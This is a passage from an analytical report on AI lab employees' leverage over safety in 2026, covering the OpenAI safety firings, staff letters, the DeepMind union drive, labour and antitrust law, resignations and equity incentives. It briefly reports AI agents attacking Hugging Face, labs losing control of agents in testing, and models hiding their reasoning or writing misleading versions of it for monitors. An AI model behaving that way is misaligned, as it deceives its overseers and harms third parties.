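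Both accounts could be partly true. An employee might have broken a real rule, and managers might have been less forgiving because they were a troublesome critic. OpenAI's leaders promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, so they presumably judged these cases to be something worse.

A similar dispute preceded the right-to-warn letter. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner later said he had removed sensitive material from a document and asked three outside researchers to comment on it. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for sending directors a memo that criticised the company's security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Two and a half years later, despite several published policies,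 OpenAI and its safety researchers still disagreed about when consulting outsiders counts as leaking.

### Would the new protections have helped?

Even the letter's own principles might not have protected the three. The third principle allowed open criticism only if staff protected trade secrets, and in this dispute the suspected danger was itself the trade secret. A researcher who wants to warn that a new design hides a model's reasoning may have to describe the design. Anthropic drew a similar line in October, when it gave METR's staff access much like that of its own employees but told those employees not to share the designs of its models with METR.

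SB 53 would give the researchers a plausible basis for a lawsuit, but winning would be difficult. Their safety work may well make them covered employees. Their conversations with Greenblatt or METR would probably not count as protected disclosures, since neither was a public authority or a colleague at OpenAI. Their internal warnings are more likely to qualify, because Balesni had taken his proposal to a director and a senior executive. The three would still need to show that they had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, rather than a worrying trend in AI design.

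If they could also show that the warnings contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. To do that, it would have to produce in court at least some of the evidence it has withheld from the public. The federal bill would improve the remedies but would probably not settle whether talking to an outside evaluator counts as a protected report.

None of the three appears to have sued, and no court or regulator has ruled on the dismissals. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He sued under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, so the court will not decide whether OpenAI retaliated against its staff.

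Politicians have applied some pressure instead. In late October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models in place until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They could only ask because they were in the minority, but from January 2027 committees under Democratic control will be able to subpoena OpenAI's documents.

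The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI had not done so by late October, when it announced that it had run a trial with evaluators from METR and Redwood Research inside the company. METR said OpenAI had removed some of the findings it could publish. Korbak also told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. His evidence is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but such fear would be a serious problem for embedded evaluators, who rely on staff to tell them where to look.

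The victims of an AI lab's safety incident can disclose it, so Nolan (2026) went slightly too far in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* by concluding that labs alone decide what the public learns about their incidents. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack only after Hugging Face told it, according to California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. But many failures have no outside victim to report them. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give his office detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Under SB 53, employees who manage these risks can take evidence of a catastrophic danger directly to Bonta, and the company may not lawfully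 punish them for it.

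## What can staff of rival labs achieve together?

An employee can report a danger to the authorities on her own, but even a successful report restrains only her own lab. Staff who want the whole field to slow down, or want every lab to refuse certain work, have to influence several employers at once. In 2026 they tried four methods:

| Method | How it puts pressure on a lab | Main cost to staff | Main legal protection | Clearest result by early December 2026 |
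|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Shows colleagues and outsiders how many people agree | Little, if managers approve | Weak in the US unless the demand concerns working conditions | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed one |
| Internal pressure | Makes executives worry about morale and departures | Time, and goodwill with managers | California law limits employers' control over staff's political activity | A cancelled donation and support for two state bills, with disputed causes |
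| Union | Lets staff bargain or strike as a group | Months of organising, and lost pay in a strike | Strong on pay and conditions, weak on choice of customers | An application for recognition |
| Quitting | Withdraws the person's work and draws attention | Salary, unvested equity and sometimes a visa | Depends on what the person discloses | Google relaxed a lifelong ban on criticism |

### A letter that managers signed too

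On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and some smaller companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that labs might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow such research. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

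The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 267 of those people signed anonymously. Willison, a software developer and blogger, reported a total of 1,324 a few days later.

Support varied between labs. According to a count from the first evening, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, which listed 10,473 OpenAI employees, but OpenAI reportedly planned to have only 8,000 by the end of the year. If it had no more than that in July, at least 4.4% of its staff had signed. Thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

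Most people risked little by signing. Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So the letter is good evidence that people at rival labs could agree on a request to government, but not that staff could make an employer do something it opposed.

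The modest request helped attract signatures. Thezvi thought many people could support preparing for a slowdown even if they disagreed about how dangerous AI was or when to slow down. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, complained that the wording played down the risk of human extinction. Stronger wording would probably have attracted fewer signatures, but politicians could read the weaker version as a call for ordinary security measures.

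John Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, signed because he thought the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. It can be enough to start joint action when each person will act if the others do. But Axios compared the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing ahead whatever the other does. If that comparison is right, a lab cannot safely slow down just because it knows its rivals' employees would like to slow down too.

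It is hard to trace any government policy to the letter. Altman said the day after its publication that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, but those talks may have started before the letter. The voluntary agreement that six companies signed with the White House in September did not set a pace. Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause on 4 June, so its position did not come from the letter. The letter may have made it easier for Amodei and Altman to call publicly for a slower pace in September, because they knew that many of their senior researchers would agree.

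### Researchers and OpenAI's politics

OpenAI's researchers seem to have had more influence over its politics, although it is not clear that they caused the changes. Some employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers in several states. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Greg Brockman's cancelled $25 million donation may be another sign of their influence.

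This kind of pressure works without a formal threat, because executives know that their best researchers have other offers. Staff also persuade by argument, which they can do every day, whereas an open letter gets attention for about a week.

OpenAI says its policy positions follow from what it sees in its technology. This explanation is compatible with staff influence, because executives learn much of what they know about the technology from researchers. It would be less compatible if executives had changed their minds because of evidence that didn't involve the researchers.

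The state bills are somewhat better evidence of influence than the donation. An audit law could lose OpenAI customers and slow its research, while cancelling a political donation would do neither. But the law would also apply to OpenAI's competitors, so supporting it was less of a sacrifice than accepting audits on its own. Curi's sources also thought that companies saw some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. If so, OpenAI would have had a reason to support a bill it found acceptable even if its researchers had said nothing.

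One person close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. The complaint suggests that people outside OpenAI had noticed the researchers' influence, but the person who made it may have disliked the company's new positions and found the researchers convenient to blame.

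California's labour code forbids employers to control employees' political activity by threatening their jobs. This gives some protection to staff who speak publicly about politics, but it does not give them a right to publish confidential information when they do. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over what it described as a breach of trust involving sensitive information, which reminded others that political speech and disclosure of confidential information can be hard to separate.

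### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's staff in London have sought formal influence. They began organising after Google dropped its pledge in February 2025 not to develop AI for weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a WIRED report. In April 2026, after reports that Google was close to a deal with the Pentagon, DeepMind members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted to seek recognition, according to Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*.

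The union announced that 98% of the vote was in favour. Nolan (2026) noted in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that only the union's members could vote. The union does not appear to have published how many members it has at DeepMind, so we can't tell from the result what most of the London staff want.

The organisers had four main demands, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. They wanted Google to stop the Israeli and American militaries from using its AI, restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Google could accept the last demand most easily because it would not lose a customer. But the right to refuse would help little if the same general-purpose model served both civilian and military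 users.

### How recognition works in Britain

British law gives a union a way to force recognition on an unwilling employer:

1. **Request.** The union writes to an employer that has at least 21 workers. The employer then has 10 working days to accept, refuse or offer talks. The CWU and a second union, Unite, wrote to Google in early May. Google refused on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, a public conciliation service, according to Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).
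2. **Application.** If talks fail, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that decides recognition disputes. At least 10% of the staff whom the union wants to represent must normally be members. The two unions applied on 12 November.
3. **Bargaining unit.** The union and the employer agree which staff the union would represent, or the committee decides for them. Reports put the group at DeepMind at between 1,000 and 1,200 people.
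4. **Ballot.** The committee can order recognition without a vote if most of the group already belong to the union. Otherwise it usually arranges a secret ballot.
5. **Bargaining.** If the union wins, it and the employer try to agree how they will negotiate. If they can't, the committee imposes a procedure that covers pay, hours and holidays.

Parliament made the process easier in the Employment Rights Act 2025. Before a ballot, unions used to have to show that a majority would probably support them. They also had to win votes from at least 40% of the group, which would be 480 people out of 1,200. Now they need only a simple majority of those who vote, so if 600 people voted, 301 votes would be enough.

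The organisers nevertheless hope that more than half of the staff will vote, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). A union that won on a very low turnout would be legally recognised, but Google would have good reason to doubt that many people would join a strike. On 1 December Steinhorn reported that the vote was coming soon but gave no date.

Google denies being obstructive. A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who opposed one, and had acted in good faith from the beginning. The CWU's John Chadfield complained that managers had passed the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a box-ticking exercise.

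Employees also told Steinhorn that DeepMind's managers had been rather timid in opposing the union, perhaps because of bad publicity over military contracts and fear of losing researchers. DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, and staff think new recruits would struggle to learn the work before the technology changed again. This fits the bargaining model, but the account comes from employees who hope to benefit from the company's fear.

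### What a DeepMind union could do about military work

Winning the ballot would not oblige Google to negotiate over its military work. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes the company as declining a request to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday", and managers have since argued that staff may negotiate only over such matters. That is the legal minimum, but an employer can agree to discuss anything else, and the union could offer something Google wanted in exchange for an ethics body or a right of refusal.

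Recognition could still make it easier for staff to act on military contracts. It would give the organisers official representatives and regular meetings with managers, which Google could not easily end the way it closed its internal forums. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff might eventually get a seat in the company's ethics reviews or on Alphabet's board. The recognition rules would not require Google to grant either.

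A strike could put more pressure on Google. Organisers have discussed a "research strike", in which staff would keep doing some of their work but refuse to significantly improve core products such as Gemini. One employee told The National that staff would discuss the idea if managers ignored formal complaints (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026). No such strike appears to have begun.

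A research strike would harm Google gradually. Existing users could keep using Gemini, but the next model might arrive late or perform worse than a rival's. The tactic suits researchers because their work matters mainly to future products. Research often fails for ordinary reasons, so managers might struggle to prove that someone was holding back. Strikers might also struggle to prove that a colleague was still working normally, which makes cheating easy. A full walkout would hurt everyone more but be much easier to verify.

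British law protects a properly balloted strike only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as pay, working conditions, duties or discipline. A strike for the right to refuse certain work might qualify, but one meant only to make Google cancel a contract probably would not. Employers can also withhold pay from staff who do only part of their job.

British unions have no protection when they call a strike to support workers in a dispute with another employer. DeepMind's staff therefore could not lawfully strike just because OpenAI had mistreated its researchers. They could share advice and publicity with staff elsewhere, and the organisers hope that British employees of OpenAI and Anthropic will copy their methods. Another union, Prospect, recently secured the right to speak to Google's staff in Britain, just after new rules on union access took effect, according to Law360's *Google Inks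 Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*.

### What American law protects

Most frontier researchers work in the United States, where federal law can protect two or more employees who act together over working conditions, even if they have no union. The law calls this concerted activity. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of seven non-union machinists whose employer had fired them for walking out together because their workshop was freezing.

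The action must be for the workers' "mutual aid or protection". In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that political advocacy could qualify if it related to people's interests as employees, but warned that some causes would be too remote. HR News discusses the case in connection with Google's 2024 firings.

Researchers could therefore probably claim protection if they campaigned together for whistleblower rights or for enough staff on their own safety team. A demand to share the benefits of automation, or to limit the replacement of researchers by AI, would also concern their jobs. They would have a much weaker case for asking their employer to refuse a military customer or to protect the public from a future model. In 2004 the federal labour board ruled against two nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home, because they were acting for their patients rather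 than for themselves. Researchers acting for humanity in general might lose for a similar reason.

Supervisors have no right to take part in protected concerted activity. Someone is a supervisor if she uses her own judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline or direct other employees, whatever her job title. The law also excludes managers who make company policy. The people whose departure would hurt a lab most may therefore have the least legal protection, and most of the well-known signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* would probably not be protected.

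An American employer may not fire workers for a lawful strike over pay or conditions, but it may permanently replace them and call them back only when a suitable job opens. Employees who refuse some tasks while being paid for the rest generally have no protection, so a DeepMind-style research strike would be legally riskier in California than a complete walkout.

A small group of employees cannot force the company to negotiate. An American employer has to bargain only with a union that has majority support, and only over wages, hours and other conditions of employment. It usually doesn't have to bargain over which products to build or whom to sell them to, although a union may be able to bargain over the effects of those decisions on jobs.

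### A pact between staff at rival labs

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks that AI researchers can get around many of these problems because they are hard to replace. He argues that if a dozen leading researchers threatened to walk out, a lab would want to negotiate whether or not the law required it. He supports the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that already helps employees who want to organise and is looking into what form their organisations might take. He does not expect them to seek formal recognition.

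Alexander proposes an agreement between staff at competing labs. Suppose OpenAI's leaders want to build a looped transformer, a type of model that can do more of its reasoning internally, where people cannot read it. They tell their researchers that Anthropic will build one if OpenAI doesn't. The researchers could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike to prevent that. If both groups made this promise, neither company would need to fear that the other would build one.

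An invented example shows why the promise has to cover both labs. If both labs avoid the risky design, each gains 3. If only one builds it, that lab gains 5 and the other gets 0. If both build it, each gains 1. Each lab does better by building the design, whatever its rival does, so both build it and end up with 1 instead of 3.

Now suppose that staff at both labs would strike if their own employer built the design, and that a strike would reduce that employer's payoff by 3. If its rival avoids the design, a lab would get 2 by building it and 3 by avoiding it. If its rival builds the design, the lab would get −2 by building it too and 0 by avoiding it. Both labs now do best by avoiding the design. But if only one lab's staff threaten to strike, that lab avoids the design and gets 0, while its rival builds it and gets 5. The staff would have hurt their own employer without preventing the design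 from being built.

The threat must also be large enough to deter each lab. In this example, a strike that lowered a lab's payoff by less than 2 would not stop it from building the design while its rival held back. A third lab could still go ahead, as Alexander admits when he mentions Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. He hopes that a pact between two groups would give governments and other companies a standard to adopt.

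Alexander is broadly right that American antitrust law treats workers more leniently than companies. The Clayton Act of 1914 states that human labour is not a commodity, and in 1941 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to a union acting in its own interest without combining with non-labour groups. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic would have no such exemption if they agreed to keep a product off the market.

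The exemption weakens once executives are involved. In 1945 the Supreme Court found that a New York electricians' union had lost it by joining with manufacturers and contractors to shut outside suppliers out of the city. Alexander recognises that a "nod-and-wink deal between Sam and Dario" would be legally doubtful. His example comes close to this, since the researchers consult their counterparts after Altman has told them why he feels unable to stop. A pact would be safer if the staff started it themselves and could connect it to their working conditions. No court appears to have ruled on such an agreement about the design of an AI model.

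He probably worries too little about the penalties. He expects them to be weak and thinks AI might reach human-level ability before a court case ends. But companies harmed by an antitrust violation can sue for three times their losses, and breaking the main antitrust statute can be a crime. Prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for clear schemes such as price-fixing, but an employee might still hesitate to become the test case.

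Secrecy also makes it hard to check that a rival has kept its promise. OpenAI's staff could check on Anthropic only if Anthropic's staff disclosed what their lab was building. OpenAI's October dismissals followed a dispute about contacts with outsiders and information on this type of design. An independent evaluator with access to both labs could confirm that neither had built it without passing on the technical details, but the labs would have to allow that.

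Staff groups could more easily help enforce promises that companies have already made in public. For example, Alexander suggests that they demand outside evaluators by a certain date and raise the alarm if the date passes without them. Executives who want to keep such a promise might welcome this, because rivals would have more reason to believe them. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in September to admit evaluators, so their staff could ask for the same thing without sharing secrets.

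### Two public resignations

Jacob Coxon, 27, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself, and said he was leaving the industry.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon argued the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not claim it was fake. He said researchers carried on because they expected a less careful competitor to win if they stopped. He was warning about where the competition would lead, and said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a rival.

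Quitting Anthropic made Jacob Coxon's warning about AI more credible because he gave up stock to do it. He had worked there for four months, and staff had to stay for six before any stock vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

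Coxon also prompted two Anthropic employees to agree with him publicly. One, Evan Hubinger, leads the company's alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay on slowing frontier AI development. The resignation may have affected the timing, but Anthropic had been calling for coordinated measures since June. The company kept training models and stayed in the race, which was Coxon's main worry.

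**Sofia Liguori** spent longer trying to change her employer from within. She had considered not returning to Google DeepMind after maternity leave because of its links to the Israeli military. A departing colleague put her in touch with the union organisers, and she stayed for another year to help them. In February 2026 she co-organised a demonstration outside the London office. She resigned in October, when she no longer felt able to work for Google.

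Her resignation led Google to relax a contract clause, though she had mainly been campaigning for something else. She and Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had left earlier that month, revealed that their contracts forbade them to criticise Google for life. Dozens of British staff discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. On 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left, and the company soon said it had dropped the lifelong restriction for new employees.

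This is unusually good evidence of influence. Kirsch had raised the clause through a formal internal disclosure in September and said that nothing changed, yet Google responded within days of the publicity. The change did not alter existing contracts, although Steinhorn later reported that the company was looking into amending them. The clause was already unenforceable against some disclosures, because British law voids any contract term that would prevent a protected whistleblowing report, but many employees did not know the limits of that protection. Google kept its agreements with the Pentagon and the Israeli government.

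### Should a worried researcher leave or stay?

A researcher who believes her lab is building something that could kill everyone may leave because she thinks it wrong to help, even if somebody else will take her place. By leaving, she can also speak more freely and show that she means what she says. If she is very hard to replace, her absence may slow the lab slightly, though joining a rival could speed that rival up. Coxon avoided that problem by leaving the industry.

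People who stay can see what is happening, influence decisions and refuse particular tasks. They can also keep a lab from filling their jobs with people who worry less about safety. Hubinger's position makes sense if he can do more for alignment at Anthropic than anywhere else. But every researcher at every lab could make that argument, and it would justify staying even if the labs ignored them all. A researcher who stays to have influence should be able to name a decision that she has changed or has a realistic chance of changing.

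Leaving uses up most of a person's leverage. Google did not have to persuade Liguori to come back, but it still had to worry about colleagues who might follow her. A threat to leave can remain effective for much longer, provided managers believe it. They will eventually stop believing an employee who repeatedly stays after the company crosses her stated limits.

Alexander therefore suggests that people who are ready to quit consider asking for something first. Staff could strengthen their threat to quit by agreeing in advance to resign together if their lab crossed a particular line. A trusted outsider could hold the names until enough people had signed. The line would be hard to write, because colleagues could disagree about whether the lab had crossed a vague one, while a precise one would let the lab do something almost identical that the wording did not cover.

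Coxon urged researchers still at the labs to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, and suggested formal agreements between rivals on the pace of development. He seems to have seen his departure as a way to start collective action rather than a substitute for it. Liguori went further and came to favour a strike over petitions.

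### Staff doubts about unreleased models

In November 2026 employees at OpenAI and Anthropic had a more immediate reason to disagree with their employers. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale, and that many employees doubted these could ever be released safely. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some said that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors.

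The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problems. Others wanted the companies to use future models only internally, and a third group wanted them to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with the risks, and some feared that their bosses would put profits first. But employees who share a worry cannot threaten to strike or resign together until they agree on what the company should do.

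Mills did not report how many employees held each view, and almost all of the sources were anonymous. Alarmed people may also be more willing to talk to a journalist. Even so, two dozen sources are far more than one or two dissidents, and Hubinger had said publicly in September that AI was developing almost too quickly for Anthropic to keep it safe.

Neither company is known to have reversed a decision because of these doubts. An OpenAI spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security, and that it might slow down or hold back even when doing so was costly. Staff may have argued for both measures, but the companies did not credit staff for them. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier.

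Employees who persuaded a lab to keep a model private might also achieve less than they wanted. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model. A lab could still use a private model to build the next one, while customers and most outside researchers could not examine it.

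## Does staff power favour safety?

Employees who distrust an unreleased model could use their leverage to keep it private, but colleagues could also use theirs to push for a faster launch or a higher share price. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff defeated the board whose job was to restrain the company. Staff power therefore favours safety only if the staff do, which depends largely on what they own, who joins and stays, and what they know.

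### How equity pulls in two directions

More than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, together making up roughly a third of the total. OpenAI bought another $7 billion of shares from staff in August 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Rahmoune's *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (2026).

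Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) estimates that the holdings of Anthropic's employees, excluding the founders, were worth about $232 billion at the listing price of $83, or nearly $44 million each on average. The average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, because early recruits own far more than recent ones. 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026) relays an estimate by Hill, a marketplace for private shares, that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million each. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026) reports a lower estimate from another firm, Sacra, of 2,800 current and former employees with at least $1 million. Sacra counted only vested equity, which may explain much of the gap.

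Such wealth can make it easier for an employee to leave on principle, but it also gives her a reason to hope that nobody slows the company down. In an invented example, an employee has $44 million in shares, of which $30 million have vested. If she resigns, she loses $14 million but is still rich. If she stays and persuades the company to delay a model, and the share price falls by 5%, she loses $2.2 million on paper. Her vested shares would fall in value even if she had resigned first.

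Nobody has measured how much this affects lab employees' opinions. Someone with $44 million may hardly notice a 5% fall, while a new recruit with $1 million may care a lot about losing $50,000.

The timing of share sales also affects whether staff leave. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, said that staff turnover at Anthropic had been very low and that the prospect of a listing had deterred people from leaving. The listing weakened that incentive to stay, because employees other than the founders could sell some shares on the first day and can sell a further 35% of their holdings after the first quarterly results. OpenAI's employees still mostly have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, and its listing may slip to 2027, according to Сарычева's *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*.

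After those first two opportunities, most of Anthropic's staff must set the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale at least 30 days ahead, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. An employee who discovers a serious danger therefore cannot quickly sell her shares before raising the alarm. But the rule makes it safer for executives to give staff the sensitive information they need to object effectively.

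Giving the money away does not fully remove the conflict. Anthropic adds three shares for every one that its longest-serving employees pledge to charity, up to half of their vested holdings. Someone who plans to donate her shares has little selfish reason to want a higher price, but she may still want one so that her donation can help people more. If she funds groups that scrutinise AI labs, those groups may also become reluctant to criticise Anthropic. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) points out that the pledge is voluntary and revocable.

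Jacob Coxon escaped most of these conflicts by leaving Anthropic before any of his stock vested. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. But thezvi noted that he had criticised both companies and that, by the day of Anthropic's listing, he had pledged to donate his equity. New recruits at OpenAI may face an easier choice than he did, because the company told staff it would end its six-month wait for vesting, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*.

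### Who joins and who stays

Resignations can change what a workforce wants even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees are seriously worried about its safety practices, and half of those 300 resign. The worried share of the remaining staff falls from 30% to 18%. If all 150 join a rival that started with the same size and mix, the rival's worried share rises to 39%. Executives will then face less opposition at the first lab and more at the second.

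Something like this may have happened between OpenAI and Anthropic. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and took a nearly identical job at Anthropic. In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) suggested that a lab's safety record was becoming a factor in recruitment.

Data on job moves fit this explanation but do not prove it. In SignalFire's 2025 figures, reported by Nolan, almost 11 engineers moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way, a higher ratio than for OpenAI. But Anthropic was hiring rapidly, and its models were popular with engineers. DeepMind also kept 78% of its recent recruits, almost the same share as Anthropic. People may stay because they trust a lab's safety work, because their stock has not vested or because a contract stops them from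 joining a rival, and we cannot tell which from a retention rate.

Anthropic seems to draw more than other labs on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Early in 2026, nearly 30 of its employees registered for one of the movement's conferences, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions*. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined. Many effective altruists worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and three of the Anthropic employees who registered were recruiters, who could bring in more people with similar views. But 30 people are a tiny part of Anthropic, and its rapid growth has probably also brought in many people who care more about the work or the stock.

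A good staff survey would answer part of this question, but no lab appears to have published one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) singles out xAI's safety framework for mentioning employee surveys, but the passage it quotes is about asking staff to predict advances in AI, which would not show whether they trust the company.

The AI Whistleblowing Initiative (AIWI) has invited staff at six companies to take an anonymous survey and promised a report, but does not appear to have published any results. Excluding impostors is difficult without learning who the respondents are, so one of AIWI's methods is to ask trivial questions that only an insider could answer. People with complaints may also be more willing than their colleagues to answer a whistleblowing group's survey.

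### What staff know that others do not

Researchers usually see a failed test or strange behaviour in training before anyone writes a report for the board. Coxon told Mills that models' awareness of being tested, once science fiction, was now "just a daily fact" of working with them. After he resigned, a colleague wrote that he had taken "the group chat public", according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Many of Anthropic's researchers had apparently been discussing the same fears in private.

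Boards depend on executives for such information, and regulators have even less direct access to it. Staff can therefore improve oversight even if they have no power to make decisions.

Staff also have limited knowledge. Google's employees did not know how far negotiations with the Pentagon had gone, and most of OpenAI's staff had not seen the evidence against Altman when they demanded his return. A researcher who is excellent at judging whether a safety test was adequate may still be a poor judge of her chief executive's honesty or of how close a rival is. Staff power probably helps safety most in disputes about things that staff have seen for themselves.

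Employees also keep some of what they know to themselves. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that they may censor themselves in front of outside reviewers, especially if all staff benefit when a model is released or the company's value rises. Some also fear breaking a confidentiality agreement. An insider quoted in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* expected official reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation", and such consequences would be hard to prove in court.

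The design of a reporting channel can make this worse. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI's channel runs through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. Staff might reveal more in private interviews with outside reviewers, as long as they believed the reviewers would protect their identities.

### The staff letter supporting SB 1047

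In September 2024, current and former lab employees publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. They warned that such models might soon help people obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for these dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). OpenAI opposed the bill because it thought it would slow innovation.

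The letter had 113 signatures when it appeared, and the bill's sponsors later counted more than 120. According to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*, 37 of the 113 worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. OpenAI already had 770 employees in late 2023, so its 15 signatories were less than 2% of its staff. DeepMind's 19 were probably also less than 2%, since unions now want to represent at least 1,000 people at its London office alone.

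The other signatories had less to fear from their employers. Some had already left the labs they were writing about, and others worked at Anthropic, which had said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The signatories included Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah and xAI's head of legal affairs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 anyway, though he acknowledged in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that it had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. Staff had more success shaping the arguments. A California State Assembly analysis quoted the right-to-warn letter and explained that the bill would strengthen labs' "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks.

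### Why signatures are a poor poll

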